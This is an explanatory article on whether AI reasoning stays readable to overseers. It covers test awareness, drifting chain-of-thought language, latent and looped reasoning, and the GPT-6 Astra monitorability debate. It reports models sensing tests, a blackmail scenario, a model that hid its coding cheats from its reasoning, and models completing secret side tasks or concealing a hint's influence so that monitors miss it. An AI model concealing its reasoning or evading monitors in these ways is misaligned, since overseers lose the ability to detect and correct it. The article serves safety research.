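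Anthropic used these descriptions to look for cases where a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. It found them at a rate above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every evaluation, and overseers would not see the problem in its written reasoning.

Work with the Jacobian lens shows that such suspicions can affect behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" early on. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for words like these, the model called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused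 in the great majority, usually on ethical grounds, so suspicion was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

#### Does a good reconstruction prove the description true?

A description that allows near-perfect reconstruction of an activation must contain a great deal of information about it, but it may still mislead a person who reads it. The verbaliser and reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a private code, as the speaker and listener networks did. If the verbaliser always wrote "lamp" for the spider pattern, the reconstructor could learn to turn "lamp" back into that pattern. In Hewitt and colleagues' work, the word "lack" made a model's answers shorter, which shows that ordinary words can affect a model in ways people don't expect. Researchers could check for a private code by testing whether reconstruction gets worse when the descriptions are reworded or given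 to a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbaliser.

The description might also contain false details that don't lower the score. Given activations from a question about medicine, the verbaliser might write that the user is a nurse asking about medicine, and the reconstructor might use only the word "medicine" to rebuild the activations. Gurnee and colleagues mention this risk of invented detail when they compare the Jacobian lens with methods that produce free text.

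Another problem is that a description can allow an accurate reconstruction without telling an overseer what the model made of its input. A model's activations depend entirely on its input and settings, so a description that repeated the input word for word would in principle let the reconstructor reproduce them perfectly by running the same model. A verbaliser that sees only one activation usually can't recover a long text exactly, but it can still score well by describing what the text is about. So "this looks like a test" might describe the text without the model having drawn that conclusion or acted on it.

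The small size of the J-space makes the score even harder to interpret. If the word patterns make up 8 per cent of the variance, a description that captured everything else would score 0.92 but omit nearly all the intermediate steps that the swaps revealed. A description of only those steps would score 0.08, though it would be far more useful to someone trying to follow the model's reasoning.

A stronger test would edit the description and check whether the model's behavior changes to match. Researchers could replace "the model suspects a test" with "the model believes this is real", rebuild the activation from the edited text and put it back into the model. If the model then behaved in line with the new description, and unrelated edits of the same size had no such effect, the description would have captured something the model uses. Researchers could also put back only the part of the activation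 that the description missed. If that part still guided the model's answers, and repeated attempts to describe it failed, it would be a better candidate for an unreadable thought than anything researchers could find with the lens.

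## Does written reasoning stay readable under training?

When a model writes out its reasoning, overseers can read the text instead of having to put the model's activations into words. The text stays readable as long as the model keeps the habits it learned from human writing after later training starts rewarding it for correct answers.

### What the reward measures

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with almost nothing but this kind of reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers skipped the usual step of showing the model worked examples first, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold it back. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but it ignored what the reasoning said. Training then made each attempt more or less likely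 according to its advantage,

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore reinforces a correct attempt equally whether it is written in clear English or in text people can't read.

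The method did include a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, and the training ran for 10,400 steps. The penalty could slow changes in the model's language, but it didn't hold the model to its original language.

Under these conditions, the by-product view predicts that both the wording and the ideas will drift, while the necessity view predicts that people will still be able to recover the ideas.

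### Two languages at once

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer.

R1-Zero's switching between languages fits the by-product view's prediction about wording. It is poor evidence that the ideas changed, since the model had learned both languages from human text and a bilingual reader could presumably follow the mixture. The reasoning also became more explicit. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had taught the model to use them. A supporter of the necessity view can point out that R1-Zero was not trained to please readers, yet it increasingly wrote out checks for errors, a step people also find useful.

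For the next model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning to train on first. These included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning after people had filtered and corrected it, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language:

*r*<sub>language</sub> = (words in the target language) / (all words).

To test how the reward for consistent language affected performance, the developers trained a much smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left performance at mathematics about the same, but made coding slightly worse. It could have affected the full-sized R1 differently.

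This reward only counts words. Reasoning that consisted of "lamp, lamp, river" would get full marks for English.

### Marinade and watchers

Something a little like this has happened in OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The reasoning of the models o3 and o4-mini contained the words "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far more often than ordinary text does. The models often used these words in several senses, and the researchers found them hard to interpret.

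The words are already English, so a dictionary doesn't help. "Watchers" may mean whoever is checking the model's work, which is a familiar idea. "Marinade" is harder to guess, and it may not mean anything. In R1-Zero's training, the advantage applied to a whole attempt, so an odd word that happened to appear in several successful attempts would become more common whether or not it had helped. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training, but any method that rewards whole attempts can produce habits like this.

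The same study provides evidence that some of the plain sentences affected what the models did. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed stated suspicions of being tested from the reasoning, and less often when they added them. A similar experiment with "marinade" would show whether that word has any effect.

### The card puzzle

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes their reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. The difficulty is usually jargon and clipped sentences, but a few passages are almost completely illegible.

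Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training and found illegible reasoning in a few kinds of task, when the model worked for a long time. The worst was in a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it began in understandable language and gradually turned into strings of card names, arrows, hyphens and skull emojis.

A patient reader can still work out some of the passage Anthropic printed. The model writes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". The puzzle seems to be a kind of solitaire with three spaces for setting cards aside, and the model seems to be listing the cards in them and counting the empty spaces. The skulls mostly appear where a plan runs out of room. So at least part of this text is bookkeeping that any card player would recognise. Other parts, such as the references to a "chunk", are hard to interpret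 without seeing the cards.

The model typically went back to writing normally shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. This is good evidence for the by-product view's claim about wording, because the same model wrote strangely when nothing outside its own reasoning depended on the text. The model could also express its results in plain language, as the necessity view would predict. This is less impressive for a card puzzle, where the result is a list of moves, because anyone can read "king of clubs to column two" without learning how the model chose it.

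Anthropic ran about 2,900 test sessions with each of several models and had AI judges score the transcripts. Mythos 5's reasoning was clearly less legible than that of Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6. But it was about as reliable a guide to the model's visible answers as the reasoning of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and a better guide than Sonnet 4.6's.

Anthropic also gave the models mathematics and physics questions with known routes to the answer. When Mythos 5 answered correctly, it had written out one of those routes about as often as other Claude models had. These questions may not require enough reasoning for the language to break down as it did in the card puzzle. Claude Sonnet 5 shows a milder version of the same change, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*. Its thinking is somewhat less legible than that of other recent models,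 mostly because it is compressed.

### Shorthand, noise or new ideas?

None of these cases shows that a model has a concept people couldn't learn. Strange text might be shorthand for a familiar idea, noise left over from training, or a label for an idea nobody has thought of, and these can all look the same. To tell them apart, researchers can change the text and let the model continue from there.

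| What the strange text is | Replace it with filler of the same length | Replace it with a plain-language translation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand for a familiar idea | Answers get worse | Answers stay as good |
| Noise | Answers stay as good | Answers stay as good |
| An idea people cannot express | Answers get worse | Answers get worse, however good the translator |

The filler has to be the same length because extra tokens might help even if the words mean nothing. New ideas are the hardest of these to establish, because a clumsy translation would also make the answers worse, and an accurate one might too if the model had come to depend on its own shorthand.

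Lanham and colleagues tried both replacements on an earlier language model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Rewording the model's reasoning hardly changed its accuracy, and a row of dots in place of the reasoning gave no benefit. When the reasoning helped, it was apparently because of the text's ordinary meaning. But that model came before the heavy reward training that seems to produce strange language.

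Jose studied 14 newer models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent. This suggests that the illegible parts were more than noise, although cutting passages out also damages the argument around them. When Jose had models answer the same questions repeatedly, legibility was unrelated to whether they were right. Even if the illegible parts do help, someone would have to translate them to find out whether they contain shorthand or new ideas.

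#### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

An AI judge's opinion that a text is illegible isn't very strong evidence. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead tested whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They showed a weak model increasingly long portions of the reasoning, recorded how often it reached the right answer after each, and averaged the results to get a score. If it was right 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning, the score would be 60 per cent.

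Roytburg and colleagues scored 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, with 81 per cent of its answers correct, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness to weaker models. The results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, and their reasoning ranked first and third. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only −0.39.

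So models don't have to become less readable as they become more capable, at least over this range. R1's high rank is encouraging because DeepSeek had trained it to write readably, though nobody knows how it would have ranked without that training. The test is a limited measure of strange language because a weak model may fail when the stronger one skips steps, even if every sentence is plain, and a person may not find the same text readable as a weak model does. The comparison also used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, which probably didn't require the most unusual reasoning.

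### Readable steps that do no work

Reasoning written in plain sentences can still be useless to the model. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the model already gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and they checked whether that answer had appeared in the text.

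Suppose a model writes ten steps. Its activations favour the correct answer from step 3, but the text doesn't reach that answer until step 8. The two differ at steps 3 to 7, so they match on half of the steps. In the experiments, they matched on 61.9 per cent of steps on average.

In 58 per cent of the 168,302 mismatches that Li and colleagues recorded, the signal for the answer had stopped changing. The model seemed to have settled on an answer but kept writing what looked like deliberation. When they replaced this text to test whether it was useful, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy more. Stopping the reasoning at one of the apparently idle steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than stopping it at a random step.

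These replacements make it unlikely that the models were usefully checking their work. But the signal follows only the correct answer. A probability of 0.3 is also closer to a leaning than a decision, although thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar results. Agreement ranged from 91 per cent for one model on a set of logic problems to 4 per cent for another on a set of planning problems. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, so the leading systems might behave differently.

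The result weakens one argument for the necessity view, which is that if a model writes sensible English while solving hard problems, solving them must require thoughts of that kind. If many of the sentences have no effect, the model may write them only because people write that way. The steps that do matter are still readable, so the result isn't evidence that the model solves problems using concepts people can't read.

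Overseers can't tell just by reading which steps are idle. Three AI judges that saw only the text classified most of the cases they examined differently from what the activations indicated. Written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the problems where text and activations agreed least, though much of this pattern came from one set of planning problems.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

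DeepSeek's examples and language reward seem to have made R1's reasoning more readable, with a small loss in performance. Training can also penalise a model for writing down bad thoughts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried this with a model that cheated on coding tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but largely stopped writing about its plans.

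Some developers therefore hide the reasoning from the graders. DeepSeek graded R1's helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. But it graded safety on the whole response, including the reasoning, which could have taught R1 to leave unsafe thoughts out of the text. Anthropic meant to hide the reasoning from graders too, but reports that technical errors exposed it in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes.

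In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It almost never succeeded at first. After researchers tuned its instructions, it succeeded in 9.2 per cent of attempts, mostly by not mentioning the side task in its reasoning. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, the rate was 14.4 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 did so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 78 per cent for Mythos Preview. These comparisons don't show whether the training errors caused these results.

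Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes one incentive for the model to conceal its thoughts, but it adds no incentive to express them clearly. R1-Zero's language drifted even though no grader judged its reasoning. Developers who hide the reasoning from graders also give up the chance to correct bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer.

A reward for consistent language doesn't depend on what the model is thinking about, so it doesn't discourage the model from writing down a plan to cheat. But it also doesn't penalize the use of ordinary words that have lost their ordinary meanings. Rewarding reasoning that a weaker model can use would come closer to testing the meaning, but might make the text much longer. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, the model whose reasoning ranked second for usefulness wrote an average of 5,716 tokens per problem, while the most concise model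 averaged 686 and ranked seventh.

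## What is lost when a model reasons without writing words?

A chain of thought is still text no matter how strange training makes it, so people can try to translate it. Two newer designs let a language model take more steps before it writes anything, leaving the intermediate results in its activations. People also call this neuralese, a name first used for messages between networks.

### Sending the last layer back to the first

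In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed a design called Coconut, in which a language model can start its next pass through the layers without choosing a token first. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe models of this kind with a formula that amounts to

*z*<sub>*k*</sub> = *h*<sub>final, *t*−1</sub>,

where the right side is the last layer's activations at one position, and *z*<sub>*k*</sub>, a "continuous thought", becomes the input at the next position, *t*. The model does this a set number of times, then goes back to writing ordinary text.

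Suppose the list for "spider" is (1, 0), the list for "ant" is (0, 1), and the last layer produces (0.8, 0.6) because the model favors "spider" but still gives "ant" some weight. If the model writes "spider", the next pass starts from (1, 0), which leaves out the weight on "ant". If it feeds (0.8, 0.6) back instead, the next pass receives both weights.

Human text contains no continuous thoughts to imitate, so models need special training to use them. Two common methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, start from written reasoning. In CODI, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps, the student uses continuous thoughts, and training makes their activations similar just before the answer. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second model that must reconstruct each written step from the matching continuous thought.

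### Running the same layers again

Jonas Geiping and colleagues took a different route in 2025. Their model runs some of its middle layers several times before it writes each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the number of layers that the activations pass through as

*L*<sub>eff</sub> = *L*<sub>fixed</sub> + *T* · *L*<sub>loop</sub>,

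where *L*<sub>fixed</sub> layers run once and *L*<sub>loop</sub> layers run *T* times. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a network with four layers that goes through the middle two three times, which makes 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. Some models loop everything. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs them all four times, so each token takes 192.

A looped model still writes a token at the end of each pass, so it can keep a chain of thought, but more computation happens between one word and the next. Continuous thoughts replace some of the text and can quickly add depth. With ten of them, the 61-layer DeepSeek model would make eleven passes, or 671 layers in a row, before it had to write anything.

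### How much fits in a word

Choosing one token from a model's vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) conveys at most 17 bits. A list of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 114,688 bits, about 6,700 times as much.

This ratio greatly overstates what a model gains, because many of those bits record tiny differences between numbers that later layers may ignore. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's workspace typically contains about 25 active word patterns. Specifying which 25 of 131,072 words these are would take about 341 bits, as much as 20 tokens. But the patterns also vary in strength, and most of the activation lies outside them, so the activation could convey much more.

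Writing a word also doesn't erase the model's other computations. In the standard design, attention lets each layer use what the layer below it computed for every earlier token, so a model that has written "spider" can still use the uncertainty about the ant that it computed earlier. But only layers later than the one that computed this uncertainty can use it directly. The written word limits only what passes from the end of the network back to the beginning, and both new designs let more information through there.

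### What continuous thoughts contain

Chang and colleagues studied continuous thoughts in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map to turn each thought into the activations that a model has when it finishes the matching written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the researchers decoded the thoughts as if the model were about to write them down, the most likely token matched the written step 38 per cent of the time.

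The thoughts contain information about familiar steps, but it is less clear that the models depend on it. When Chang and colleagues removed every continuous thought, only 10.7 per cent of the answers changed. Small edits to an early thought changed between 21 and 25 per cent, but the researchers had chosen those edits to push the model towards a particular answer. When they gave a model the thoughts from a different problem, 2.5 per cent of its answers changed, compared with 95 per cent when they swapped written reasoning in the same way. They conclude that the thoughts faithfully encode the reasoning, but their figures fit better with models that keep a summary of the reasoning there and seldom need it.

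Arithmetic provides firmer evidence. To find how long John needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, a written solution computes 3 × 400 = 1,200 and then 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60. The intermediate result to look for in the model's unwritten reasoning is therefore 1,200. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered some intermediate results of this kind from both Coconut and CODI. Cywiński and colleagues showed that CODI's thoughts can store such results by swapping activations.

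On everyday questions, the same paper's attempts to read the thoughts mostly failed. SIM-CoT's decoder gave nearly the same phrase for every thought, beginning with "People", and the logit lens mostly produced short, unreadable tokens. Earlier studies found that models answer such questions just as well with their continuous thoughts removed, so the thoughts may have contained no reasoning, rather than reasoning that people can't read.

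### Can a monitor do without the text?

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind* also tests whether overseers can still detect when a hint sways a model. The researchers made four versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two used continuous thoughts. Each version got school mathematics problems or everyday questions, sometimes with a user's guess at the answer.

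Because the guess was always correct, a monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without it, and couldn't just look for wrong answers. Some versions of the model ignored the guesses at first, and the researchers trained all the versions further until they often followed the guesses.

They then trained monitors to detect this, some that read text and others that were probes on the model's activations. The table gives the monitors' average scores on problems from a different source than the ones they were trained on. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the two versions with continuous thoughts, the text consists of words that the logit lens recovered.

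| Version of the model | Mathematics, from text | Mathematics, from activations | Everyday questions, from text | Everyday questions, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Writes its steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the written steps helped show when the user's guess had changed the model's answer. In those cases, the model's last calculation contradicted its answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. The text was much less useful on everyday questions, because the model could easily write plausible support for whatever the user had guessed.

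The researchers conclude that monitorability depends more on the task, and on access to the model's activations, than on whether the model writes its reasoning down. In the first row of the table, the version that wrote no reasoning and had no continuous thoughts was about as easy to monitor as the one that wrote out its steps. That version could solve only about a quarter of the mathematics problems without guessing. A less reassuring possibility, then, is that a monitor could score well by recognising problems that were too hard for the model, without reading any reasoning.

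A probe trained on labelled examples can evidently detect a habit that researchers already know about, at least in a small model they taught to have it. A person reading a chain of thought might notice a plan that nobody expected, but nobody would have had the examples needed to train a probe for that plan.

### More loops, fewer admissions

That comparison did not include looped models. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested two of them, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which can run with different numbers of loops without retraining. They ran each model with four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task. Five kinds gave the right answer in the question, presented as a user's guess. The other three included a condition that should affect the answer. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned using the guess or condition.

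A model that gets an answer right may not have needed the guess, so the researchers calculated how many acknowledgements to expect at a minimum:

*R* = (*P*<sub>with</sub> − *P*<sub>without</sub>) / *P*<sub>with</sub>,

where the two *P*s are the model's success rates with and without the guess. If the guess raises success from 40 to 80 per cent, *R* is 0.5, and at least half of the correct answers depended on it. If the monitor finds an acknowledgement in only 30 per cent of them, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. Scores can't go above 100.

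The number of loops mattered most clearly when the researchers told the models to keep the guess's influence out of their reasoning. When the smaller model went from four loops to eight, its score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering. The other five kinds of task showed no consistent fall. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the rate of correct answers explained the changes. On one logic puzzle, the model with four loops kept referring to the user's guess and treated it as the target. With six loops it used the guess as a check, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. In examples like this one, the text became less faithful but no harder to read.

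Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With no instruction to conceal, it averaged 81 per cent and the others between 67 and 77. So looping doesn't automatically make a model less monitorable, although these models differ in many other ways and two loops is a mild case. The Ouro results have a different weakness. Those models loop four times by default, and eight loops may disturb them in ways that wouldn't occur in a model trained with eight. Wang and colleagues also cite September work by Kuhn and colleagues that, according to its title, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable in one setting.

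### GPT-6 Astra

By then, looping had spread beyond small experimental models. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, based on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, its coming flagship model. Gizmodo's *This Is the Worst Possible Time for OpenAI* described the report as saying that OpenAI had used the technique only to a "limited" degree.

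OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but in October Wang and colleagues still described Astra's looped design as speculation.

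Pachocki's figure doesn't give the number of layers between one written token and the next, because OpenAI never published that number for GPT-4. Alexander guesses 120 for GPT-4, which would give Astra at most 240. That increase is modest compared with what continuous thoughts allow, since one doubles the depth and ten multiply it by eleven.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the relevant tests. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, had to infer something about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The monitor usually did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it saw only the chain of thought, but it did better when it saw only Astra's actions and answers.

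Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly so, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. The gap remained in two sets of tasks, where the hint or other intervention affected Astra's answers but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra also had more control over what it wrote, and could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the reasoning a task required.

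#### What Astra can do in silence

When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, Astra could still do far more than earlier models. One way to measure this ability is by how long the tasks a model can complete would take people. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff had earlier estimated the length of task that models complete in half of their attempts without a chain of thought. They found that this length doubled roughly every year and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

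*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. That would be more than two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. But Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours, with no upper limit. Several readers objected to the assumption, and one pointed out that Astra's skills are so uneven that a single figure may mean little.

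The same tests contain a clearer sign of unwritten reasoning. Astra's score on competition mathematics problems rose by about 12 points when the researchers added 500 counting numbers to the end of each problem. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more positions to compute in. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit when they gave an earlier model a row of dots.

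Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote questions that required several facts in a row and told the models to answer immediately. One group asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a city's airport bears. The questions identified the city in increasingly roundabout ways:

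| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the one farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 24 questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. Subramani also made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

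#### Is the loop responsible?

Subramani suspects that looping gives a model extra chances to retrieve stored facts. If an ordinary model stores a fact in its early layers but determines only in its late layers that the fact is needed, it has to write a token before it can run the early layers again. A looped model can rerun the layers in its loop without writing a token. If so, 240 layers made by looping could support longer chains of facts than 240 separate layers, unless the separate layers stored the same facts in several places.

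Alexander argues nearly the opposite on Astral Codex Ten. He says a new layer gives a model room for more knowledge, while repeating a layer only lets the model apply the same knowledge again. Both effects may be real, so depth alone is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing words.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. It found that this control grew along with the ability to work without writing. OpenAI doesn't directly say in its statement whether looping increased that ability. To find out, it would have to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without the loops.

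#### The alarm and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news about recurrent depth, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that, after the release, he found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that investigators were able to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face largely because they could read the agents' chains of thought.

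OpenAI also seemed to be going against its own advice. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had called the chance to monitor chains of thought "fragile" and urged developers to study how to preserve it. They said looped models might have less need to write out their steps. Pachocki was a co-author, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out.

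The less worried commentators mostly focus on depth. Alexander argues that the important factor is how long a model can compute before it has to write something down. Companies have added layers for years without objection, and a loop that doubles a model's depth is no more dangerous than doubling its layers. Hashim also thinks that a model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth must still write down much of its reasoning, so its reasoning would hardly count as neuralese.

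The two sides are partly answering different questions. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Alexander's argument doesn't rule this out, because the number of loops is easy to raise. He points to two obstacles to adding more loops. Each one uses computing power that could go toward writing more tokens, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to loop until it has finished a problem.

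Pachocki expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Whatever Astra's design turns out to be, the tests on it support his view in one respect, because a model that can do more in a single pass needs to write out less of its reasoning.

### Silent, but perhaps still translatable

The silent steps may still be concepts people can read. If Astra answers the question about Ulm by going through the Danube, Belgrade and the inventor, each step is something anyone can look up. The steps are no longer written out, but a tool such as the Jacobian lens might still recover them from the activations. Astra could also have reached some answers by shortcuts that skip these steps. The answers alone can't show whether it did, and only OpenAI can look inside the model to check.

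The models with continuous thoughts are publicly available, but they are a weak test of the by-product view. CODI and SIM-CoT learned from written solutions, so under both views their thoughts should contain familiar intermediate results. A model that learned to use continuous thoughts from reward alone, with no written steps to imitate, would be a harder test. If researchers could still find the intermediate result 1,200 in its thoughts on John's problem, the demands of arithmetic would be a better explanation than imitation, though the model's earlier training on human text would remain a possible source. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind* leaves open whether, after such training, continuous thoughts would reveal even a model's reliance on a hint.

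When a model's reasoning is no longer written down, overseers lose the ability to read it without special tools, even if the content can be translated. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days before release and could see the model's chain of thought for two of them. To read silent steps, Apollo would have needed access to Astra's activations and a method of translating them that it had reason to trust.
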